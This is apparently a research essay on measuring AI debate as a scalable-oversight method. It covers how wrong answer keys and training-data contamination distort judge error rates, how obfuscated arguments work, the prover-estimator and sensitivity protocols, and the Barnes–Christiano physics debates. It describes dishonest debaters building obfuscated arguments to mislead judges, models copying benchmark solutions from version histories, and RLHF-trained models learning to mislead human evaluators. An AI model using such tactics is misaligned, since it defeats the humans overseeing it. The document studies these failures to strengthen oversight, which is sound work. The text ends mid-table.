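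The program was indeed wrong, but the true average is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first neighbor and one to return to the center. It then needs 3 more steps on average, because each time it leaves the center it has an even chance of going back to the neighbor it has already visited. A weaker critique of the same program had miscalculated the average as 6, concluded that the formula was right in this case and left the judge leaning toward acceptance. Checking the verdicts against an answer key would not reveal that one arithmetic mistake produced the right verdict and another helped produce a wrong one.

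In miniF2F-Lean, the checker verifies every step of a formal proof, so a proof with a gap fails even if the theorem is true. An experimenter can be sure that an accepted proof is sound, but only for problems that someone has translated into a formal language.

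## Errors in the answer key and answers already known

People or language models write most answer keys and make mistakes, so few keys are as reliable as a program that verifies formal proofs. Wrong keys can raise or lower the measured error rate. Many of the questions have also been online for years, and the measured rate falls when the judge or the debaters already know the answers. Either effect could be mistaken for a change in how common obfuscated arguments are.

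### How a wrong key changes the error rate

Take questions with two possible answers. Let d be the true debate error, meaning the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer that is really wrong, and let k be the share of questions on which the key is wrong. The verdict disagrees with the key when exactly one of them is wrong. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the key's:

measured error = d(1 − k) + k(1 − d)

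The first term counts wrong verdicts scored against a correct key, and the second counts right verdicts scored against a wrong key. With d = 5% and k = 4%, the terms are 4.8% and 3.8%, so the measured error is 8.6%. If the judge does better than guessing, independent mistakes in the key make debate look worse than it is.

Often the mistakes are not independent. A misconception that misled the question writer may also mislead the judge, and a language model that wrote the key may have the same blind spots as the model that judges. Suppose the judge agrees with every wrong key. On 4% of questions, the judge is then wrong but gets credit for being right, so a true error of 5% is measured as 1%. If s is the share of questions on which the verdict and the key are both wrong, then in general:

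measured error = d + k − 2s

If the judge is instead right whenever the key is wrong, s is zero and the measured error is 9%. So the same true error can measure anywhere from 1% to 9%, depending on how many of the key's mistakes the judge shares.

An experimenter can recheck the key wherever it disagrees with a verdict. In the independent case, this uncovers the key errors behind the 3.8%, and correcting them lowers the measured error rate to 4.8%, close to the true rate. In the correlated case, rechecking finds no key errors, because the judge agrees with the key wherever the key is wrong. To find these shared mistakes, the experimenter must also check a sample of the questions on which the verdict and the key agree.

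Comparisons between procedures are more robust to errors in the answer key. If the key's mistakes are independent of the judge's in both procedures, the measured gap between the procedures is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2k, where k is the fraction of answers in the key that are wrong. If 4% are wrong, a ten-point advantage for debate would appear as 9.2 points.

### How often keys are wrong

The 4% figure may be too low for difficult questions. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released the next month, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 problems were corrected and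 12 removed, leaving 338. Scores rose for all models, but their rankings stayed similar, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This fits the formula, in which a faulty key distorts an absolute error rate more than a comparison.

Expert review also left errors in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from real projects in which tests decide whether a model's fix is correct. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI had kept 500. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reexamined each of 138 problems that the o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is at least 16% of the full set. The most common flaw was a test that required details not given in the problem. For example, one set of tests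 imports a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix fails if it has no function of that name.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that they passed incomplete fixes. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the main problem engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher. The earlier audit was likely to miss such tests because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

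These sets measure coding and mathematical ability, not debate, and a broken task doesn't always have a wrong answer in its key. But any debate experiment that used them would have had the same flaws.

Even with a correct key, a program that compares answers with it can grade them wrongly. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition-level mathematics problems, then had two language models grade GPT-5's answers against the key. The graders disagreed on about 8% of the answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and traced 14 to mistakes in the dataset that the cleaning had missed. In the rest, the older grader was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it couldn't tell whether two mathematical expressions were equal.

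One of the surviving mistakes concerned pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, the largest being 3 and 1. But 9 and 2 also qualify, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 had given a more general answer that included this pair, and the better grader marked it wrong because it had been told to trust the key.

### Faulty tests in debates about code

When a judge accepts or rejects a single program, tests that are too strict can make a correct acceptance look wrong, and tests that are too weak can do the same to a correct rejection.

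Elasky and colleagues encountered this problem in early debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. One task asks for a series with one entry for each day in a date range and specifies that both end dates count. January 1 to January 10 is therefore ten days, but the test expects nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge endorsed them, but the programs failed the test.

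In these early experiments, judges of debates accepted 90% of the solutions that the tests rejected, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to flaws in the tasks and tests. If the tests were right, the figures would mean that debate often misled judges. They argue that such flaws hurt debate more than consultancy because a critic benefits from pointing out that valid code will fail a mistaken test. But a judge who was persuaded by that objection would reject the code, as the test does, so the mistake would not count as an error. The high false acceptance rate seems to fit cases like the date range better, where the debaters and the judge all read the task correctly.

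Elasky and colleagues then had language models review every task, using the debates as evidence, and flagged 646 tasks. They recorded 552 ambiguous specifications, 358 faulty tests and 243 tests that a trivial program could pass; some tasks had more than one problem. These counts are rough, because the researchers checked only five of the models' judgments against those of a stronger model. The review did find nine of ten bugs that users had already reported publicly.

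Elasky and colleagues left BigCodeBench out of their main experiments. They also abandoned two other datasets, APPS (a set of programming problems) and Omni-MATH, because the answers were unreliable. When they later added mathematics, they first had to improve the labels of one of the datasets, AnswerBench-IMO.

### Judges who try to match the key

The answers to QuALITY's story questions are less reliable than the way the questions were selected suggests. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters whether the answer in the key was right. Debaters rated it as arguable 10% of the time and as probably or definitely wrong 3% of the time. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that a judge could reach only about 92.5% accuracy. Judges of debates between people had an error rate of 16%, so on this estimate the key could account for nearly half of their errors.

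But when the researchers looked for causes, they blamed a bad question in only 13% of the wrongly decided debates, or about 2% of all debates. Their instructions to judges may explain part of the difference. They asked judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and told everyone how the questions had been written. A judge who follows this instruction well will agree with some wrong keys, which makes the measured error too low.

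Target questions have no question writer to second-guess. Michael and colleagues point out that when debate is used in practice, the meaning of an ambiguous question depends on who is asking and why. The debaters would need to know this or learn it from the judge, and a dishonest debater might persuade the judge to accept a misleading interpretation.

### Questions and answers in the training data

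A model may have seen a test question, its answer or its source text during training, which researchers call contamination. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to elicit memorized details from three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original fix or specifics of the problem statement for at least some problems.

Contamination can also make a model's answers match a faulty key. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem statement doesn't explicitly mention. The model's private reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. If such a model judged debates, it could confirm an unfair key from memory, and nobody would notice the mistake.

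Some models can find the answers during the test. The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

In a debate, the effect of contamination depends on who has seen the material. A judge who remembers the answer can ignore the arguments. An honest debater who remembers a published solution can explain the flaw without discovering it. Both make the measured error lower than it would be on new questions. When debaters can read the whole source text, remembering it helps them little. Michael and colleagues note that GPT-4's training data probably included the public-domain stories they used, which didn't matter while GPT-4 was only a debater but could matter if it were the judge.

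Keeping questions private reduces the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems, although OpenAI, which funded the project, has exclusive access to some of the others.

### What a judge-alone baseline can and cannot reveal

The simplest way to check whether a judge already knows the answers is to ask it the same questions without a debate. Before 91% of the debates in Michael and colleagues' study, the human judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they had almost no prior knowledge. GPT-4-Turbo, which judged many of Khan and colleagues' story debates, was right 48% of the time on its own, so there is no sign that it could use any memory of the stories.

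By contrast, the judge in Radhakrishnan's experiment was right about 67% of the time without a debate. If a judge knows a share c of the answers and guesses between two options on the rest, its accuracy without a debate is c + (1 − c)/2. An accuracy of 67% therefore corresponds to knowing 34% of the answers. If the judge never gave up an answer it knew during a debate, all of its errors would fall on the other 66% of questions. It erred in 22% of debates, so its error rate on those questions would be about 33%.

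This is only an approximation, because real judges don't simply know or guess. A judge who is right half the time might know half the answers and hold false beliefs about the rest. The baseline also doesn't show whether the judge remembered an answer, worked it out, or inferred it from the wording of the options. This matters less for the error rate than for deciding how to replace the questions, since a judge can't remember the answer to a new question but may still be able to work it out.

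Testing the judge on the question alone can also miss memories that surface during a debate, such as when a judge recognizes a story only after a debater quotes a line from it. Most importantly, this test doesn't measure what the debaters remember. An experimenter could look for signs that the debaters remember the older material by comparing the error rate on older questions with the rate on equally difficult questions written after the debaters' training.

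### Benchmarks that models have nearly solved

As models improve, errors in the answer key cause a larger share of the remaining disagreements. The table assumes that 4% of the key's answers are wrong and that these errors are independent of the judge's mistakes.

| True debate error | Measured error | Share of disagreements due to a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.4% | 14% |
| 5% | 8.6% | 44% |
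| 1% | 4.9% | 80% |

The measured error hardly falls below 4%, however good the judge becomes, unless the judge starts making the same mistakes as the answer key. Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed in a similar way, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least 16% of the problems were flawed, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would have scored about 84% at most.

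Elasky and colleagues rejected four datasets because their models already scored as high as the accuracy of the labels allowed. These were two sets of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves), the original ARC-AGI, and HumanEval+, a set of programming problems.

Errors in the answer key distort the false acceptance rate especially when the proposer is rarely wrong. Suppose it writes 1,000 programs, of which 950 are correct, and the tests mistakenly fail 2% of the correct ones, or 19 programs. The key then lists 69 programs as wrong. A judge who makes no mistakes accepts 19 of those 69, for an apparent false acceptance rate of 28%. Someone searching these 19 debates for obfuscated arguments would be studying sound arguments for correct programs.

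### Removing disputed questions

The easiest way to clean an answer key is to discard every question that experts disagree on or that is worded unclearly. Khan and colleagues, Michael and colleagues, and GPQA all selected questions partly this way.

Removing disputed questions gives a more accurate error rate for the questions that remain, but these are no longer typical of the original set. Suppose judges are wrong on 4% of 900 clear questions and 14% of 100 disputed ones. Their true error rate is 5% overall, but removing the disputed questions lowers it to 4%, even if the original key had no errors. Target questions will include many that experts would dispute. Removing disputed questions might also remove opportunities for obfuscation, which is a separate issue.

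Cleaning a dataset can remove whole types of question. Ballon and colleagues set aside 247 Omni-MATH problems, including 115 that asked for a proof and 54 that asked for an estimate, because a grader can't check responses to them against a single reference answer. But supervisors will want debate to assess this kind of work, where the reasoning matters or no exact answer is available.

Repairing questions preserves more of the original variety. Ballon and colleagues edited 647 problems, often by adding missing information. Elasky and colleagues rewrote 768 BigCodeBench tasks and excluded only four, each of which had two reasonable interpretations that led to opposite verdicts. But a repair can settle a dispute arbitrarily. For the date-range task, Elasky and colleagues changed the instructions to match the test, so the answer that both debaters had reasonably given became wrong.

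When nobody can establish the right answer to a question, experimenters can still hold the debate and report the result separately. These results can't count toward the error rate, but they show how often judges give confident verdicts on questions that divide experts.

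## Is obfuscation rarer where answers can be checked?

Obfuscated arguments are probably rarer in the question sets researchers have used so far than they will be on target questions. This is partly because researchers remove disputed questions, and partly because of how people check answers and how short most debates are. But a known answer does not in itself prevent obfuscation, because an experimenter can be certain of an answer while neither debater can find the flaw in an argument against it.

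### Why it may be rarer

The evidence that establishes an answer, such as a line in a story or an input that makes a program fail, often also gives the honest debater a short refutation. A debater at least as capable as the person who wrote the answer key can usually find that evidence.

Checking helps more against false solutions than against false objections, because one failing input can prove a program wrong but no single input can prove it right. If a dishonest critic says only that a correct program of 2,000 lines must have a bug somewhere, the proposer has no quick way to prove otherwise. A judge can require the critic to name an input, which the proposer can then trace through the program. Without such a rule, critics can still make vague objections to correct work, even on a task with a perfect automatic checker.

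Selecting questions by validator agreement also removes some opportunities for obfuscation. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the candidate questions have a false answer backed by a persuasive argument whose flaw is hard to find. Each validator answers these questions correctly half the time and the other questions 90% of the time. If a dataset keeps only questions that two validators both answer correctly, it will keep 25% of the questions with a persuasive false argument and 81% of the rest. The share with such an argument falls from 20% to about 7%. GPQA's Diamond set requires this kind of agreement between two experts. The effect will be weaker if only a skilled debater would think of the persuasive argument, since validators answer without hearing a debate.

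The debates are also short. Most of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 debates were limited to three turns of 150 words, which leaves room for about 30 claims of 15 words each. A judge can read all 30, whereas the construction from formal logic depends on there being too many claims for anyone to check. A dishonest debater can refer to a longer argument without writing it out, but the judge then has little reason to believe it.

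Fixed answer options limit the dishonest debater further, because it has to defend a false answer that someone else chose, and it can't propose one that would be easier to hide.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to counter obfuscation, to train small Llama models on QuALITY questions. To save computing time, they restricted how far the debaters could break down a claim. They acknowledge that this excluded the long chains of dependent claims in which obfuscation arises, and they did not measure obfuscation.

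Their training failed for more basic reasons. The models' sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the smallest model's accuracy in assessing them stayed at around 60%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But the models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they may have been too weak. Either way, the experiment doesn't show whether obfuscation is a problem on QuALITY.

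### Why a known answer is no protection

Suppose an experimenter secretly picks two prime numbers, multiplies them and publishes the product. The question is which of two ranges contains the smaller prime. If the primes are 83 and 97, the product is 8,051, and the smaller prime must be below 90 because 90 × 90 is 8,100. The two ranges could be 2 to 45 and 46 to 89. The experimenter picked the primes, so they know the answer is 46 to 89 without having to factor 8,051.

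The dishonest debater defends the answer 2 to 45 by elimination. It divides the other range into 46–56, 57–67, 68–78 and 79–89, and claims of each that it contains no factor of 8,051. Only the claim about 79–89 is false. With numbers this small, anyone can find the false claim by trying each possible factor. If the prime factors have 300 digits each, nobody knows a practical way to find the false claim, and the debater can keep halving the ranges about a thousand times.

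As it stands, this question would mainly test ignorance, because neither debater knows where the smaller prime lies. To create an obfuscated argument, the experimenter tells both debaters the right answer but not the primes. Both then know that the dishonest argument contains a false claim, but neither knows which one. The honest debater gains nothing by repeating what the experimenter said, since its opponent can claim to have heard the opposite, so it must also argue by elimination, claiming that no part of the lower range contains a factor. The judge sees two long lists of claims, and a spot check would almost certainly find no mistake in either. The experimenter, who has the primes, could mark every claim in both lists as true or false.

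This is a variant of the RSA-2048 example in which the honest debater cannot use a primality test. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar case, in which someone has chosen the primes and kept them secret.

Experts are often in a similar position to debaters who have been told the answer, so telling them is less artificial than it may seem. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Their confidence may rest on experience and on concepts the layperson lacks. A model trained on a very large number of examples could also reliably recognize a right answer but be unable to find the flaw in an argument that uses different concepts. Barnes and Christiano's own examples of obfuscation came from physics problems, for which they could label one answer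 honest and the other dishonest.

The same gap can arise when the key comes from a later outcome or an expensive experiment. A trial with 10,000 patients may eventually show whether a new drug prevents heart attacks, but if the drug fails, the trial may not show which of a hundred assumptions in the case for it was wrong. Debaters who argue before the results arrive have only those assumptions to discuss. The same applies when an experimenter trains two large AI models to find out which design works better.

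A wrong verdict on these questions may mean only that the debaters couldn't predict the outcome, so an experimenter looking for obfuscation should first confirm that the debater model predicts such outcomes reliably on its own.

### Questions built around a hidden answer

An experimenter can produce any number of prime-factor questions with known answers, since multiplying primes is easy. Several other hard problems can also be built from their answers, but not all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of hash functions, which scramble an input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it from the result. An experimenter can choose an input, publish its hash and ask for the input. But if the task is to find an input whose hash equals a fixed value, such as all zeros, the experimenter can't choose the answer in advance and has to search for one like everybody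 else.

Hard problems with a planted answer may therefore have a structure that other hard problems lack. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting the honest debater exploit that structure. The debater could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of its opponent the same kind of question about the product. If the copy claimed to know which ranges were empty, the debater, knowing the factors, could prove it wrong. This would suggest that the opponent had also been bluffing about the original number. One commenter objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that nobody yet knew how to show that the two problems were similar enough for such an answer to count against the opponent.

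One participant in the same discussion argues that weaker forms of obfuscation are frequent, for example when the task is to find the best option and a longer search might turn up a better one. Giving one debater more computing time can show whether the answer changes. Factoring is more extreme, because a search reveals almost nothing until it finds a factor. Another participant suspects that outside such special cases, a large false argument will soon contradict itself. The prime-factor question proves that obfuscation is possible when the answer is known, but if this suspicion is right, obfuscation is much rarer than that example suggests.

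### Four kinds of question

A question can have an answer key but no short refutation, or the reverse.

| | The honest debater has a short refutation | The honest debater has no short refutation |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer key** | Which of two answers about a story is right, when one line rules out the other? | Which of two ranges contains the smaller of two secret primes? |
| **No answer key** | Is this large code change safe to merge, when a debater has found an input that crashes it? | Which of two research programs will do more to make AI systems safe? |

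Obfuscated arguments can succeed only on questions in the right-hand column. If the same share of checkable and target questions belongs there, an experimenter has no reason to expect obfuscation to be rarer on the checkable ones. All else being equal, the measured error rate will be too low if a larger share of the target questions belongs there, and too high if a smaller share does.

Most questions in the existing datasets probably belong in the top left cell, because researchers chose questions with a definite answer that other people could confirm, and such answers tend to come with short reasons. An experimenter could correct some of this imbalance by adding questions from the top right cell.

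Target questions are harder to place. Buhl and colleagues have in mind research tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days, not counting time to run experiments. One example is choosing a rule for what an AI model should keep in its cache while it operates a computer. A quick test might expose a bad rule, which would put the question in the bottom left cell. They also want AI systems to help prioritize research directions, and a mistaken claim about which direction will succeed may have no short refutation.

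Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't rest on arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify, but they don't estimate how many. The measured error rate is more likely to be too low than too high, because researchers have chosen checkable questions whose answers can be justified briefly, and supervisors will also face decisions that can't be.

### Prover-estimator debate and stable arguments

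The theory behind newer protocols describes more exactly which arguments are vulnerable. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the prover answers the question and divides the case for its answer into sub-claims. The estimator estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, but doesn't have to identify a false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that sub-claim in turn. After several rounds, a human judges the last sub-claim directly. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's next estimates, or the human's judgment, differ from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover predicted.

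Suppose a dishonest prover divides a range into ten parts and claims, for each part, that it doesn't contain the prime. The estimator replies that exactly one claim is false and that all ten are equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't find the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing, and the estimator never has to find the prime.

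A dishonest estimator can use the same strategy against a sound argument. If a proof has 60 necessary steps, the estimator can claim that one unknown step is wrong and so give each step a more than 98% chance of being right. An honest prover knows that every step is right, but it can't show that any single estimate is off by as much as two points. The protocol is therefore useful only if small doubts about the sub-claims cannot overturn honest arguments.

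Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this property, called stability, using a number ρ (rho). An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. They published a corrected version of this definition in July 2026 because the original had led to an error in their main theorem.

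Their example is the claim that more than half of the studies of a drug find it effective. Say 60 out of 90 do. The claim fails only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. If each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is at most 3, so the chance of 15 or more is at most 3/15, or 20%. That is four times 5%, and the calculation gives the same ratio for any other starting probability, so ρ is 4. The bound also holds if the studies share a flaw and tend to be wrong together.

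| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Average doubt per item needed to make the conclusion certainly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies find the drug effective | 15 | 4 | 25% |
| 46 of 90 studies find the drug effective | 1 | 46 | 2.2% |
| A proof with 60 necessary steps | 1 | 60 | 1.7% |

An experimenter could be equally sure of the right answer in all three cases. The answer key would contain "yes" for both drug questions, although the argument is more than ten times as fragile when only 46 studies agree. Stability is a property of the argument, so an experimenter can't determine it from the answer key.

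An honest prover needs only one stable argument. For a piece of software, it could offer many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one test matter little. If it has only fragile arguments, it can lose even though both debaters know its answer is right. The protection against false answers doesn't depend on stability, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect their protocol to err toward rejecting fragile arguments, whether true or false. Anyone testing it would need to report false rejections separately.

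Stability may be lowest where answer keys are most reliable. Mathematics has some of the best answer keys, but a proof usually fails if one step does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast proofs with scientific conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, where no single result is decisive. A target question of the scientific kind might suit their protocol better than a mathematics problem with a perfect key. For mathematical sub-claims, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can verify.

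### What the 2026 protocol changes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. One debater again divides its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Its opponent calculates how sensitive the argument is to errors in the sub-claims, using a measure mathematically equivalent to ρ. If the result is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that sub-claim until a human judges the last one.

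The opponent can expose a false claim by challenging sub-claims at random, without knowing where the flaw is. If a debater claims that 60 of 90 studies support the drug when no majority does, at least 15 of those 60 sub-claims must be false, so a random pick finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If the debate goes through three levels of this kind, the chance of ending at a claim that the judge can see is false is at least 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 200 times would expose the false claim with a probability of about 96%, even though the full argument would contain 90 × 90 × 90, or 729,000, claims at the lowest level. If each level were instead a proof with 60 necessary steps, the guaranteed chance of exposing a false step would be only 1 in 216,000 per debate.

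In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee against dishonesty holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on how the prover plays. The new protocol's guarantee holds for every individual question, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Both protocols assume that the honest debater can answer the sub-claims it raises and that the human judges the final sub-claim correctly.

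The new protocol doesn't extend debate to more fragile arguments. Li and colleagues prove that if each of an argument's d levels has a sensitivity of ρ, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human judgments to find a flaw reliably. They call their protocol instance-optimal because no other protocol can do substantially better on the same argument. The proof assumes, as earlier theoretical work on debate does, that a protocol can ask people for judgments but can't use any knowledge of how they reach them.

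Under these rules, neither debater could settle the prime-factor question, even though the experimenter knows the answer from the start. Both can argue only by elimination, so one mistake would overturn either argument. A debater who lists many ranges at once exceeds the sensitivity limit. One who halves the range each time has a ρ of only 2 but needs about a thousand levels and about 2^1000 judgments, which is impossible.

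## What has been seen of obfuscation on questions with known answers

The prime-factor question shows that a false argument can have a flaw that neither debater can find, even when the experimenter knows the answer. But it is a constructed example, and doesn't show that such an argument has ever won a real debate. To find out whether one has, an experimenter has to separate obfuscation from the other reasons honest debaters lose.

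### A test for lost debates

Suppose the judge has accepted a false answer. Four questions, asked in order, identify the cause.

| Question | Cause of the loss if the answer is no | How an experimenter can check |
|---|---|---|
| Did the honest debater know that the conclusion was false? | Ignorance | Ask the debater the question several times without a debate |
| Did the argument for it contain a flaw? | A wrong answer key, or a question with two reasonable readings | Have an expert recheck the key and the wording |
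| Could the honest debater have found the flaw with the effort available? | Obfuscation | Let the debater search again with much more time |
| Would the judge have accepted the flaw once someone pointed it out? | A biased or weak judge | Show the judge the flaw and ask for a new verdict |

If all four answers are yes, the honest debater simply missed the flaw or failed to mention it. The loss counts as obfuscation in the strict sense only if the debater could not have found the flaw. Buhl and colleagues use the same definition.

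"The effort available" has to be specified as a number, because a debater can't find a flaw that takes an hour to spot in a ten-minute debate but could in a longer one. An experimenter could therefore double the search time repeatedly and record how many flaws the debater finds each time. If the number keeps rising, the debater was rushed or weak, but if it hardly changes after several doublings, obfuscation becomes a plausible explanation.

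The test applies only when the judge accepts a false answer. An honest debater can also lose while defending a sound argument, because the critic insists that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Experimenters should count these losses separately, since the argument has no flaw to find.

A critic can also know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained with reference answers was slow to learn to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge was at fault, but a critic that recognized wrong solutions without being able to locate the mistakes would also have improved slowly. Checking whether its critiques of wrong solutions named a real mistake would help to decide between these explanations. The overall learning rate can't distinguish them, partly because the critic also had to persuade the judge to accept right solutions, which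 contain no mistake that changes the answer.

### The physics debates

The best evidence of obfuscation comes from the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano staged between people in 2020. The debaters knew more physics than the judges, whom the researchers recruited online. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who paid attention but probably couldn't solve the harder problems used in the debates. Another person, who didn't see the debate, answered questions about what the problem meant.

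One problem is to work out how the water level changes when floating icebergs containing different things melt. For example, 900 kg of ice floating in fresh water pushes aside 900 liters and melts into 900 liters, so the level stays the same. An air bubble in the ice makes almost no difference because air weighs so little. But if the ice contains 40 kg of iron, which has a volume of about 5 liters, the iceberg pushes aside 940 liters while it floats. After the ice melts, the iron sinks, and the meltwater and iron together take up only about 905 liters, so the level falls.

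Barnes told Filan that a debater had exploited this problem by using "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice alone and sometimes the ice with the air inside it. An honest debater can point out such a trick, and the researchers made this easier by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could stand in for the copy. The researchers also changed the rules to deal with evasive answers and misleading implications, but they found no such fix for obfuscated arguments.

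Their recipe for building an obfuscated argument uses sub-claims that have an even chance of being true if the dishonest answer is wrong. Each sub-claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to help prove the dishonest answer if the judge accepts it. The dishonest debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that the answer follows from it.

Suppose the dishonest debater must argue that the water level in a straight-sided tank stays the same when the iceberg containing iron melts. It could claim that the total force on the floor of the tank doesn't change, so the water level doesn't either. The total force is indeed unchanged, because the contents weigh the same before and after. But the iron now rests on the floor and the water exerts less of the force, so the inference is wrong. Many physicists would notice this, which makes the sub-claim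 a poor choice for obfuscation. A better one would leave a physicist unsure whether the sub-claim or the inference was wrong.

The debater repeats the procedure to defend each part. After many repetitions, it may end up defending a true claim. Otherwise, it has collected many substantial false claims that it is allowed to assume, and from those it can easily defend a false conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano wrote arguments of this kind for three problems, about the icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree in which the answers to lower questions are supposed to imply the answer to the question above. At the early branches, the two couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by checking every node. A commenter noticed that the honest debater in the ball tree had spread its doubt evenly over the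 parts of the argument, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of two honest trees for comparison, and these were long too. One had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The other, for the iceberg problem, had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a claim for the judge to decide. A judge therefore couldn't identify the dishonest argument by its length. An expert can explain the iceberg problem in a few sentences only by assuming that a floating object displaces its own weight of water. A judge who doubts this needs an argument about the forces on the iceberg, and Barnes and Christiano found that they would have to rebuild part of their honest tree to include one.

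The final claims in the honest trees were also hard to judge. In the larger tree, the debaters' biggest disagreement over a final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

### How strong the physics evidence is

By the test above, the physics arguments are the closest reported match to obfuscation. The experimenters had an answer they labeled honest for each problem, and the arguments against it contained deliberate flaws. But the honest debater may have been able to find those flaws. If the dishonest trees were about as large as the honest ones, a physicist could have found the flaws by checking every node, though they would have been hard to find during a debate that follows a single branch.

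One reader of the post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments, so that each could quote and attack any part of the other's. According to the reply, this does work when the argument is short enough to write down. The case for unfindable flaws therefore depends on whether the dishonest debater can keep expanding the tree of arguments well beyond the examples. Barnes and Christiano give reasons to expect this, but people did not debate trees of that size.

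Barnes and Christiano also don't report how often obfuscation decided debates. They write only that, as far as they can tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. In debates without a fixed structure, they found it less obvious that obfuscation helped, because the dishonest debater could already use ambiguity or draw attention away from weak points.

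When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that this had not been tested systematically. She would have welcomed such experiments, but pointed out that AI models might be able to use the strategy even if people are not naturally good at it. If so, human debates could make obfuscation look rarer than it would be between models.

How easily someone can spot obfuscation may also depend on the subject. Barnes told Filan that she might be suspicious of an obfuscated argument in mechanics, where arguments about energy tend to be simpler than arguments about forces, but that in quantum physics she wouldn't know what a reasonable argument looks like. A judge usually wouldn't know either. An expert whose suspicion comes from having solved many similar problems may be unable to justify it to a judge.

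Buhl and colleagues call obfuscation the main way a debate protocol could fail to reproduce the result of examining the whole argument, and Li and colleagues call it a major obstacle for earlier protocols. Both cite Barnes's 2020 work. Their concern is well founded in theory, but these citations add no new observations of how often obfuscation occurs.

### Wrong answers that convinced people

Two experiments from 2024 produced wrong answers that were hard for evaluators to recognize, although neither involved a debate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In practice, the reward usually comes from an automatic substitute for human ratings.

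They trained one model to answer QuALITY's story questions and argue for its answers, and another to write programs for APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each task, the researchers picked 250 questions and had people judge outputs from before and after training. The 35 people who judged the story answers could read the passage and had three minutes per question. The ten who judged the programs were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes and could run each program on their own inputs.

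| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
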